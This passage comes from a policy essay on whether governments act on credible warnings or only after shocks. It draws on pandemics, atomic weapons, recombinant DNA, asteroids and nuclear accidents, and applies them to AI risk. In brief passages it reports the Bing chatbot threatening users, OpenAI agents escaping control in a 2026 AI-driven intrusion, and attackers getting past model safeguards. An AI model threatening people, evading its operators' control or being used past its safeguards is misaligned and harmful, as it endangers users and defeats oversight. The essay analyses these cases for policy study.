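The paper reports the coefficients directly as percentages, treating 0.318 for avian flu as a 32% increase in entries and 0.706 for COVID-19 as an increase of almost 70%. This approximation is good only for small coefficients. The intercept of 3.238 strongly suggests that the model uses the logarithm of the number of entries. Without logarithms, the intercept should be close to the average number of entries, which was about 40. With them, it implies e^3.238, or about 25 entries, in a quarter when every disease is at its average level, which is believable. If the model does use logarithms, the results for Congress are as follows.

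| Disease | One standard deviation | Coefficient | Authors' reading | With logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | about 685 cases | 0.160 | 16% | 17% |
| Avian flu | about 8 cases | 0.318 | 32% | 37% |
| COVID-19 | about 1.73 million cases | 0.706 | almost 70% | 103% |

The estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for avian flu runs from about 9% to 73%.

The correction matters most for the newspaper. Its COVID-19 coefficient is 3.394, which the paper reports as an increase of more than 300%, but with logarithms it implies a roughly thirtyfold increase. Even that figure cannot hold across the whole pandemic. The WHO's count rose by more than 9 million cases, or over five standard deviations, between April and June 2020, and the formula would then predict billions of stories in one quarter. The coefficient is evidence that coverage grew enormously, but not a usable estimate of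 how much.

A standardised coefficient also does not measure how strongly Congress responds to each case, because one standard deviation is 8 cases for avian flu and about 1.73 million for COVID-19. Dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation suggests that one more avian flu case was associated with about 4% more entries, the same increase as for nearly 100,000 more COVID-19 cases. A new H5N1 case in 2005 might have been the start of a pandemic, whereas officials learned nothing new from one more COVID-19 case in mid-2020, so the difference does not show that members cared that much more about each bird flu patient.

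The size of a standard deviation also depends on the period studied. There was no COVID-19 in about 100 of the 103 quarters. Starting in 1975 would have added 80 more quarters without it, reducing both the standard deviation and the standardised coefficient by about 25%, even though Congress had behaved no differently. Comparing 0.318 with 0.706 therefore does not settle whether gradual or rapid growth has the stronger influence. The model also includes no variables for Katrina or Bush's request for money, so its estimate for avian flu may reflect speeches that members made for other reasons.

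The authors also examined the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress enacted between March and August 2020. The first, which provided $8.3 billion, went from introduction to law in two days. The CARES Act, passed later in March, authorised $2 trillion. These laws paid for testing and treatment, supported households and businesses, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. None was meant to change institutions to prevent another pandemic. Anderson, Albright and colleagues, in *Learning from Crisis*, similarly report that attention to COVID-19 led governors and state health agencies to take significant emergency action.

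DeLeo's theory predicts this pattern, but lack of time cannot fully explain it. Legislators who could write a $2 trillion law within weeks could have written a shorter one about prevention. They probably put relief first because millions of people needed it immediately, while protection from the next pandemic was less urgent. DeLeo and colleagues add that members were working remotely and had fewer chances to exchange ideas. Writing while the pandemic continued, DeLeo and colleagues expected reform once it receded, and Congress did pass some preparedness measures in December 2022.

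### How much harm came first

Avian flu is weaker evidence about dangers that have no precedent. H5N1 had already done some harm, though on a small scale, killing more than 150 people by the time PAHPA passed. Officials also knew from the 1918 pandemic what influenza could do. Troy puts that pandemic's toll at about 50 million deaths worldwide, 500,000 of them in the United States. The episode therefore shows that a government can act on a few distant deaths when people remember a catastrophe of the same kind, but not that measurements would be enough without those deaths or that memory.

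In an earlier scare, officials seem to have acted because a few cases reminded them of the 1918 flu pandemic. In February 1976 the CDC identified a swine flu virus in samples from five people in an outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, including a 19-year-old soldier who had died. Health officials believed that the virus was of the same type as the one from 1918. The federal government set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials halted the campaign, and no pandemic followed. Five infections are too few to show a trend, so gradually accumulating evidence cannot explain the response.

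Nanotechnology, another subject in DeLeo's book, is closer to a danger without victims. Congress passed its main nanotechnology law in 2003, which funded research and called for some study of social and environmental effects but did not restrict what companies could make. This is only one case, but it fits the suspicion that projected harm alone is more likely to lead to studies than to costly rules.

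The influenza laws did not impose heavy costs on powerful groups either. PREPA limited vaccine makers' legal liability, and under Bush's strategy the government promised to buy their products. The case therefore does not rule out the narrower claim that governments need a disaster before they will impose heavy costs on an industry.

H5N1 has since been another test. In March 2024 American officials announced that it had infected dairy cattle, and about six months later it had reached 319 herds in 14 states. DeLeo told Bentley University, where he teaches, that the outbreak was "a potential watershed moment" for American policy on new kinds of influenza. His theory implies that preparedness laws are easier to pass at that stage than during a pandemic, but it doesn't predict whether officials will take enough notice to try.

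### When people dispute the indicators

DeLeo himself doubts that the influenza case applies everywhere. He wrote in *Information Matters…Sometimes* that people rarely challenge public health's counts of cases and deaths because the field has long based decisions on data. By contrast, politicians argue over how to measure the economy, and conservative and industry groups scrutinise average temperatures in the hope of weakening the case for climate policy. American politicians have since disputed COVID-19 case and death counts, so even health data may be challenged once costly decisions depend on them.

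He also argues that numbers lead to policy only if organised interests are ready to fight over it. *Show Me the Numbers*, a study of reports from government agencies to legislatures, found that including data made an agency more influential, but only if the agency was centralised. This may be because a centralised agency can present a single set of figures, while scattered offices may publish several.

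Indicators that measure only a cause, such as carbon dioxide levels or scores on tests of AI capability, are at a further disadvantage, because most officials have to rely on experts to judge whether the cause will lead to harm.

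## The view that credible warnings can be enough

Officials have sometimes taken experts' word for a danger before there were any known cases, which suggests that a credible warning can be enough without a disaster or a rising trend of harm. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who also runs a campaign to educate the public about AI risk, defended this view in *Warning Shots: A Theory*, an August 2026 post. He was answering the common belief that governments will ignore the danger from AI until something like Chernobyl happens. Several people had told him they hoped for such an event.

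### The self-interest of the powerful

Krueger thinks people who hold this belief are comparing AI with the wrong dangers. An oil spill or a terrorist attack rarely threatens the lives of the people who govern, so they can safely wait for the first one, and some may prefer to do nothing until public anger forces them to act. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including politicians, and might come without a smaller accident first. Krueger therefore expects politicians who understand the danger to treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

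In this view, the main obstacle is that politicians aren't paying attention or have believed misleading stories, and campaigners can address both. Krueger adds that concern about AI has grown throughout his fifteen years in the debate, and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks public statements and less harmful incidents can draw attention too, and that job losses might create the political will to stop AI even if no system escapes control.

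The argument holds only if leaders think the catastrophe is likely enough to threaten them personally and see restraint as the way to avoid it. They could instead decide that it is safer to get the technology before a rival does. The company heads Stuart Russell described are a problem for Krueger's argument, because they are powerful people who apparently understand the risk and carry on anyway.

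One reader of the post objected, much as Bryan Walsh might, that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only when something visceral happens. But the reader thought concrete scenarios might have the same effect as a real event. Examples are *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI development could go wrong, and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones. The reader also suggested that a video game might reach a different audience.

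A scenario can make a danger vivid, but some people are also waiting for evidence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this partly to the large gap between the harm AI has done so far and the harm its critics predict. Atomic weapons, recombinant DNA and asteroids are useful tests of whether credible warnings can be enough, because in each case authorities acted before any catastrophe of the feared kind had occurred.

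### Atomic weapons before 1945

Krueger prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. The history supports him on this point. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) explains that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret because of its military uses. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. By the end of April 1939 the *New York Times* had published an article on possible large fission explosions, and Germany had begun a secret project. Britain, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States all had programmes by 1941.

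The American government was moved to act by a warning that an enemy, Germany, might be working on an atomic weapon. Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to send this warning to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*. People often cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page case study by Katja Grace that examined whether this story is true.

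According to Ord, the letter achieved less than its fame suggests. Roosevelt gave his support, but the work then spent three years under a badly run committee with little money. British scientists got ahead and sent the Americans their main findings, known as the MAUD report. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working for the British, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two pressed the case in Washington. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

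A president's belief in a warning was not enough to produce serious action. Someone below the president also had to pass on the evidence, and a determined visitor had to bypass the official who had not done so.

Warnings that asked for restraint did much worse. In early 1939 Szilard urged other physicists to keep their chain reaction results secret. He struggled to persuade Enrico Fermi, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. In July 1945 about 70 scientists on the American project signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but President Truman almost certainly never saw it before Hiroshima. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why the scientists had so little influence. Langosco accepts that people who want influence need to understand well the institutions they deal with,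 but is less sure of the report's stronger claim that only decision makers can reliably affect decisions.

Krueger also points out that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, and disagreed only on the details. But they began negotiating in 1946, after the bombs had killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so this is not an example of restraint without a disaster. The details also mattered. The United States wanted international controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and tested its own in 1949. Leaders on both sides came to know that a nuclear war could kill them, and for decades they responded mainly by building more weapons.

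The atomic case therefore supports half of Krueger's theory. Powerful people took an unprecedented danger seriously because experts warned them, but they didn't conclude that they should hold back. The war partly explains why they didn't, and Ord cautions that newer technologies may not face the same arms race, since they are not weapons and the world is not on the brink of total war. Whether this is true of AI depends on how far governments see it as a source of military and economic power.

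### Recombinant DNA

Biologists warned about the risks of their own work on recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. By the early 1970s they could splice viral and bacterial DNA together and put the result into bacteria, often *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some feared they might accidentally make a microbe more virulent or more resistant to antibiotics, although nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism.

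*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes what followed. At a conference in June 1973, scientists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risk. In 1974 the academy's panel recommended that researchers postpone certain experiments, that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee, and that experts hold an international conference. NIH created the committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended safety standards matched to the presumed risk of each experiment. These became the NIH guidelines of June 1976.

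The guidelines sorted laboratories into four levels. The lowest was for organisms that scientists considered harmless, and the highest required airlocks, special ventilation and protective clothing. The guidelines also provided for what Environmental Law Reporter (1977) calls biological containment, the use of weakened strains of *E. coli* that were less likely to survive outside the laboratory.

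The researchers who gave the warning would themselves lose time and money if NIH accepted it. This probably made them more believable than outside critics, though it also gave them considerable influence over the rules. The burden fell on fairly few laboratories, most of which depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce the guidelines without a new law by threatening to withdraw funding. NIH director Donald Fredrickson preferred guidelines partly because the agency could revise them easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

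Some people still objected. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought that NIH had a conflict of interest, because it would regulate research that it also funded. Friends of the Earth sued to require a full study of the environmental effects before research continued. The law article *Germ line gene editing* quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy" and doing it in private.

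Congress found it much harder to agree on rules for everyone. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, and most companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 the Environmental Law Reporter reported a near consensus that some federal law would come. Members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and four committees held extensive hearings in 1977. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

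One reason was a dispute over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Kennedy defended local governments' right to go further, while the main House bill had a strong override clause. Universities also lobbied, and The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the chairman of a House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement bill. A very similar dispute over state powers held up the law on oil spills until the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, but no accident ended the dispute over local rules.

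But the case for a law was also getting weaker. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which is hostile to regulation, reports that by April 1977 several of the scientists who had first called for caution had concluded that they had vastly overstated the danger. That June, 137 people at the annual conference where the alarm had begun wrote to Congress to oppose Kennedy's bill. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and twice in 1980, and in 1981 it exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of this research did not accidentally produce any new epidemic pathogens.

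Congress may therefore have been right not to pass the bills, so their failure is not clear evidence of neglect. No one can tell whether Congress would have acted if the evidence had gone the other way. The episode does show that a warning from insiders can produce binding conditions on research within about three years, as long as a single funder can impose them.

### Asteroid impact

Astronomers had a harder time getting attention. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, notes that the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the danger of a large impact in 1941. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what to do about an asteroid on a collision course, but no action followed. Around 1980 several lines of research came together, including the theory of Luis and Walter Alvarez and colleagues that an asteroid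 six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the hazard in 1981.

The policy entrepreneur was George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree who chaired the House science committee. A tribute published by NASA credits his leadership for Congress's first request, in 1991, that the agency study the impact threat. The resulting Spaceguard Report of 1992 proposed a systematic search. Brown's committee argued that an impact was extremely unlikely, but that its consequences would be so large that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat (statement reproduced in NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements*, 2008). Morrison (2002) recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* that a decade earlier the committee had found very little support elsewhere.

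In July 1994 the fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks that amateur astronomers could see with small telescopes. The House science committee responded by amending a bill to require a plan from NASA by February 1995, according to a NASA notice issued the next month. The plan was to set out how to catalogue, within ten years, every asteroid and comet over 1 kilometre across whose orbit crosses the Earth's. NASA put Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, in charge of the planning committee.

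NASA was slow to pay for the search. At a House hearing in May 1998, Representative Dana Rohrabacher criticised the agency for spending less than Shoemaker's committee had suggested, and Representative Ralph Hall asked whether there had to be a calamity before anyone took the matter seriously. NASA's witness said the agency had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year and would find 90% of the objects over 1 kilometre within a decade. Congress mandated that target the same year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*.

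The second mandate came in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, which required the agency to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. Objects of this size could devastate a region. An earlier version of the measure, which set the threshold at 100 metres, passed the House science committee by voice vote. According to the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), press accounts of asteroids passing close to the Earth had raised public awareness. The best-known scare of the period involved the asteroid Apophis, which for a few days in December 2004 seemed to have a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. The scare may have helped the bill pass, but it didn't prompt the bill, which Rohrabacher had first introduced in June 2004.

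No industry fought the search, and the main resistance came from NASA, which had to carry it out. Edward Weiler, a senior NASA official, told the committee in 2002 that it was premature to look for smaller objects, and that NASA should not take part if the work used ground-based telescopes.

Money was the larger problem. The committee's bill authorised $20 million a year for two years. By 2009, according to *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says*, NASA estimated that it needed between $800 million and $1 billion over 12 to 15 years. The bill's $40 million would have covered at most 5% of that cost.

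When Congress ordered the search for near-Earth asteroids over 1 kilometre across, astronomers knew of about 200, some 20% of the total (Hyman, *How we track near Earth asteroids*, 2025). The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) judged that NASA had come close to the 90% target by 2009, about a year after the deadline. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 of these asteroids, with an estimated 50 still to find, which makes the catalogue about 95% complete.

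By 2025, 11,373 objects over 140 metres had been found, or 45% of the estimated total, and about 14,000 remained. A NASA official put the share found at about 40% in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). It was about 15% in 2009. At the average rate since then, NASA would reach 90% around 2049, though a new space telescope should shorten this considerably. Mainzer (2025) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* that the agency had missed the 2020 target because it lacked telescopes sensitive enough to spot faint, distant objects. The new telescope was then about two and a half years from launch.

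Both mandates came before the explosion over Chelyabinsk in 2013. The explosion may have influenced NASA's move in 2016 to make planetary defence a formal responsibility. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, by Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, connects that move with growing concern about impacts.

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. In February 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 rose to 3.1%, a record for an object of its size or larger. Within about a week, further observations had reduced the estimate almost to zero. The asteroid is only about 60 metres across, which is large enough that it could destroy a city but well below the 140-metre limit in the law. In May 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on planetary defence. The hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection*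 (2025), describes a review of existing programmes, including progress on the 140-metre survey, and does not propose a search for smaller objects.

The asteroid case is also a partial test of Krueger's claim about self-interest. A large impact would threaten members of Congress like everyone else, and experts told them so several times, yet NASA was spending only $3 million a year on the search in 1998. A defender of Krueger could answer that this was reasonable. Chapman put the chance of an impact by an object over 1 kilometre at about one in a thousand per century, so someone with forty years to live had roughly a 1 in 2,500 chance of seeing one. If that is why leaders spent so little, then knowing that a catastrophe could kill them is not enough to motivate them unless they also think it is likely enough to happen in their lifetimes.

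### Harmless spectacles and fiction

Shoemaker–Levy 9 is the best evidence that a spectacle can influence officials without hurting anyone. The comet made Congress and NASA act faster, but it helped people who were already prepared to use it. Brown's committee had asked for a study three years earlier, and the Spaceguard Report already contained a proposal.

The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, had a much larger effect. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an American admiral who dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch." But a satellite passing overhead made a much stronger impression on most Americans than the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs or a long-range missile test that August, of which they had been only vaguely aware. In 1958 Congress created NASA and approved new federal money for science education, again to compete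 with a rival. The episode supports the claim a reader made to Krueger that belief follows vivid experience, and shows that the experience can be harmless.

Sputnik and the comet were also real events, so they gave people evidence as well as a strong image. The comet's series of impacts showed doubters that large impacts still happen. Fiction cannot provide such evidence, and its influence is less clear. Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama* and Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's *Lucifer's Hammer* were popular 1970s novels about threatening objects from space, and the film *Meteor* came out in 1979. Chapman was unsure whether any of them contributed to scientists' interest in the hazard around 1980. The Spaceguard Report did take its name from Clarke's novel, in which governments set up the Spaceguard search only after an asteroid has destroyed several Italian cities.

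Fiction may have mattered more in 1998. In March an astronomer publicly suggested that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, might hit the Earth in 2028. Other astronomers corrected the error a day later, but it had already made headlines around the world. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two expensive films about impacts, came out in May and July. Chapman wrote in October that the films were beginning to make people take the hazard more seriously. The House hearing took place in the same few months, so it is hard to separate the effects of the films, the false alarm and several years of pressure from Congress. The false alarm also made reporters less willing to trust astronomers.

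A clearer example comes from computer security. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and asked his senior general whether this could happen. The general reported that the problem was worse than the president thought. Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers in September 1984. The film prompted the question, but experts inside the government had to be able to answer it. The directive also required little of anyone outside the government.

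Stories can also make the wrong danger vivid. When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned, "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend the riskier experiments while an eight-member citizens' board studied the matter. The city council then let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. The image helped put the subject on the city's agenda, but it would have been a poor guide for writing the rules.

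### When warnings have been enough

In each of the three cases, experts asked for more than one thing. Comparing the requests within a case is more informative than comparing whole cases, because the danger and many of the people involved stay the same.

| Request | Cost of agreeing | Main resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep fission results secret | Credit for discoveries | Some leading physicists | Failed in 1939 |
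| Build the bomb before Germany does | About $1.8 billion | Slow officials | A bomb by 1945 |
| Restrict risky DNA experiments | Delay and safer laboratories | Scattered critics | Moratorium, then guidelines |
| Extend DNA rules to everyone by law | Federal control of universities and companies | Universities, many biologists, disputes over local powers | No federal law |
| Find asteroids over 1 km | A few million dollars a year | Little | About 95% found |
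| Find asteroids over 140 m | Up to $1 billion | NASA's reluctance, tight budgets | About 45% found |

For DNA and asteroids, the cheaper request succeeded and the more expensive one failed or fell far behind schedule. The bomb is an exception, as it was by far the most expensive item on the list. But it promised an advantage over an enemy, while individual physicists gained nothing from secrecy and risked a rival publishing first. Authorities seem to act on a warning alone when the response is cheap and no organised group objects, or when it also gives them something they already want.

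It probably helps if few people have to cooperate, but this is not enough. Only a few physicists understood chain reactions in early 1939, fewer than the number of laboratories working on recombinant DNA a few years after the technique appeared. But one funder could hold nearly all the biologists to the same rules, while no one had that power over physicists in Paris, New York and Berlin.

Three cases cannot support a much broader conclusion. All three were chosen because authorities acted, so they share the selection problem of studies that cover only disasters, and they cannot show how often warnings succeed. Cost and opposition tend to rise together, so the table cannot show which matters more. None of the successful requests required a profitable industry to give up its main product, whereas the ozone warnings of 1974 eventually did.

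The experts who issue public statements about AI want measures that would burden companies and governments to very different degrees. Rules on testing and reporting resemble the DNA guidelines, at least while the burden on companies stays light. Halting the development of more capable systems would require rival companies and governments to give up something they badly want, which is closer to what Szilard asked of physicists in 1939.

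## The view that a shock comes too late or teaches the wrong lesson

Halting the development of more capable AI would be expensive, and authorities have seldom taken expensive measures on a warning alone. Many campaigners for a halt therefore expect to need a shock. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* (2025) that they shouldn't count on one. He observes that people with politically hopeless AI proposals often reassure critics that some AI-driven event will soon make the proposals popular. He doubts that such an event will come in time, that people will recognise it, or that it will help those waiting for it.

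### Why a useful shock may not come

Safeguards on AI models may prevent small harms without preventing a large one. Until recently, misused models did little harm mainly because they weren't much help to people trying to cause it. As models improve, developers will have to rely on safeguards that stop them from assisting such people. Leicht expects these safeguards to stop most amateurs. The people who get past them will be determined groups that search for loopholes or run stolen models with the protections removed, and they may do damage in proportion to their effort.

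Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and 10 well-funded groups try to cause harm with AI each year. If 1% of the amateurs succeed, causing ten small incidents, and 10% of the groups succeed, causing one large one, the first incident will probably be small. Safeguards that stop 99.9% of the amateurs who would have succeeded and half of the groups would cut the expected numbers to 0.01 small incidents and 0.5 large ones a year, and raise the chance that the first incident is large from 9% to 98%. The safeguards are well worth having because they halve the number of large attacks, but a smaller incident would rarely come first as a warning.

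This argument depends on safeguards holding for every capable model that amateurs can obtain. Leicht accepts that it might fail if open models, which anyone can download and modify, catch up with the best closed ones. The argument also concerns deliberate misuse, and applies less to accidents during developers' own tests.

Near misses could provide a warning, but Leicht thinks they get very little political attention. A developer might catch a dangerous model before releasing it, or a supplier might become suspicious just before sending a pathogen that an AI agent had ordered. He expects such cases to be useful in presentations but to make few national headlines. If AI failures become more likely without first becoming larger, the public may notice no change until one causes serious harm.

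The asteroid case suggests this view is too pessimistic. A comet that hit Jupiter and several asteroids that missed the Earth helped put the danger on Congress's agenda. But astronomers publish their observations, while most near misses in AI happen inside companies. The incidents that companies disclosed from July 2026 on are therefore a better test.

Even a serious harm may not look like an AI problem at first. After a large cyberattack, people would notice the failed computers and power cuts long before anyone established how the attackers had become so capable. Governments would then tighten the security of power companies and leave AI models alone. People might also attribute more convincing scam emails only to better scammers. The cause of a disease could take even longer to establish. Leicht gives the example of COVID-19, where serious discussion of whether the virus came from a laboratory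 became widespread only in 2021, after the disease had killed millions of people. Scientists still dispute the answer.

In July 2026, the AI models behind the intrusion were identified quickly. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, described the intrusion as AI-driven in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI named its own models as the source a few days later. But Hugging Face had the expertise to recognise an AI agent, and OpenAI had reason to look through its own records. A hospital that criminals attacked with a stolen model would have neither advantage.

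Leicht also expected in 2025 that AI would reduce employment too gradually to cause a shock. He thought firms would hire slightly fewer junior staff each year, with no single month bad enough to make headlines. He has since changed his emphasis. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an August 2026 interview, he says politicians have so many reasons to publicise AI job losses that a few local cases could make the losses a major issue.

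### When the first shock is about something else

Developers have the most reason to prevent the worst harms, so Leicht suspects that the first harm they fail to prevent will be a less serious one. For example, a fake video of a senior official might cause a stock market panic. Congress could respond with a sensible law on fake videos that did nothing about loss of control.

The issue also affects whom politicians consult. If the shock is about jobs, they will call unions and employers, who may distrust the specialists now working on AI policy or even blame them for the technology. Luck matters too. Leicht thinks the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 was a fairly marginal technical event that became a sensation because of media coverage and the stock market's reaction.

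He worries most that the first shock will use up the opportunity. By the time a more relevant one arrives, parties will have taken positions and passed laws. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications on France's border with Germany, which the German army went around in 1940. He writes that there will at best be "one AI Maginot Line", so it matters where governments build it. The comparison is loose, since France started building before Hitler came to power, but a government that has just acted on AI may well feel it has done enough.

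American politics in 2026 provided two possible examples. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* suggests that a law on chatbots would let members of Congress claim they had acted, while harder questions such as autonomous weapons stayed deadlocked. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, an alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia used the Hugging Face attack to defend open models. Hugging Face had needed Chinese open models to investigate and respond, because restrictions on American models got in the way. This was a real lesson, but it had little to do with why OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

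### Whether people recognise a warning

Some sceptics say they will take the danger from AI seriously once there has been a warning shot. A warning shot is by definition an event that makes a larger danger believable, so these sceptics are promising only to believe in the danger when something convinces them. Other people can't act on that promise because the sceptics haven't specified what would convince them.

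Any event that falls short of disaster can reasonably be interpreted in at least two ways. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several users, and Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. Some observers saw the threats as an early failure to control an AI system, while many others found them funny because the chatbot couldn't carry them out. Similarly, some people conclude from the Cold War's nuclear false alarms that the world was lucky, and others that the safeguards worked.

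People who reason correctly can still disagree about whether an event is a warning, often because they held different beliefs beforehand. Suppose two people both think there is a 10% chance that humans will lose control of advanced AI, and a system then disobeys its operators. The first thinks such disobedience is five times as likely if the danger is real, so she should raise her estimate to about 36%. The second thinks ordinary software faults would make it equally likely either way, so he should keep his estimate at 10%.

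Reactions to the Hugging Face attack were similar. When a Platformer journalist posted about OpenAI's agents, some people replied that the attack was a marketing stunt, and others that a program without intentions was nothing to worry about. Replies to one journalist are a poor sample of public opinion, but they suggest that sceptics can explain away even real damage to another company.

This objection is strongest for ambiguous events. People didn't need a theory to understand what it meant when radiation detectors went off in Sweden in 1986. People can also learn the theory before the event. By the time a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, scientists had spent over a decade explaining that an impact had probably killed the dinosaurs.

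A contributor to the discussion of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests asking politicians, military leaders and others to agree in advance which events would require action. This would make it harder for them to dismiss such an event later, though they might still argue about whether it met the description. The event that occurs may also be one nobody thought to include.

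### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power has had several shocks, with very different results. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, discusses them in *When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?* (2025).

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reformed operator training and emergency planning. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and compares their performance to put pressure on their owners.

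Other countries studied the accident but signed no treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its voluntary standards, and in 1982 it began sending experts to inspect plants when governments invited them. The Option Space argues that no treaty followed because the accident did no harm abroad and exposed faults that the United States could correct by itself.

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986, and contaminated much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected the fallout two days later. No treaty obliged it to warn its neighbours. Within five months, governments agreed on two binding conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance after them.

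These treaties set out what countries should do after an accident. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. That treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Like the relief laws that Congress passed during COVID-19, the quick response to Chernobyl dealt with the effects of a disaster and left prevention for later.

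In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed stronger rules for the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the convention's members settled for a non-binding declaration. The largest changes were national. Japan created a new regulator, and Germany decided to close all its reactors.

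The three nuclear accidents partly support the claim that shocks teach the wrong lesson. Governments mostly corrected the fault that had just embarrassed them, such as poor training after Three Mile Island and secrecy after Chernobyl. The accidents also turned many people against nuclear power, and where utilities burned more coal instead, the extra air pollution killed people. This is one of Wiener's risk–risk trade-offs. It is hard to know how much the accidents contributed to the retreat from nuclear power, because American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island.

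But the history of nuclear safety is evidence against Leicht's claim that the first shock matters most. Three Mile Island did not use up the opportunity for reform. After Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators founded an association modelled on INPO, which the US industry had created in response to Three Mile Island.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space concludes that a shock is most likely to lead to an international agreement if five conditions hold:

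- A trusted institution already exists that can bring countries together and draft a treaty.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests are aligned.
- A solution is available.

A rough application to the three accidents looks like this.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
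| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm across borders | No | Extensive | Limited |
| Aligned interests | Little demand for a treaty | Yes, despite the Cold War | Divided over binding rules |
| Available solution | Voluntary standards | IAEA guidelines to build on | Proposals for stricter rules |
| International result | No treaty | Two conventions | Non-binding plan |

The IAEA existed at the time of every accident, and each accident had a clear cause, so neither condition can explain why the results differed. Harm across borders fits the results much better. However, Chernobyl exposed an obvious gap in international law, which the two conventions had filled by the time of Fukushima. Governments may have agreed on less in 2011 partly because those conventions were already in place.

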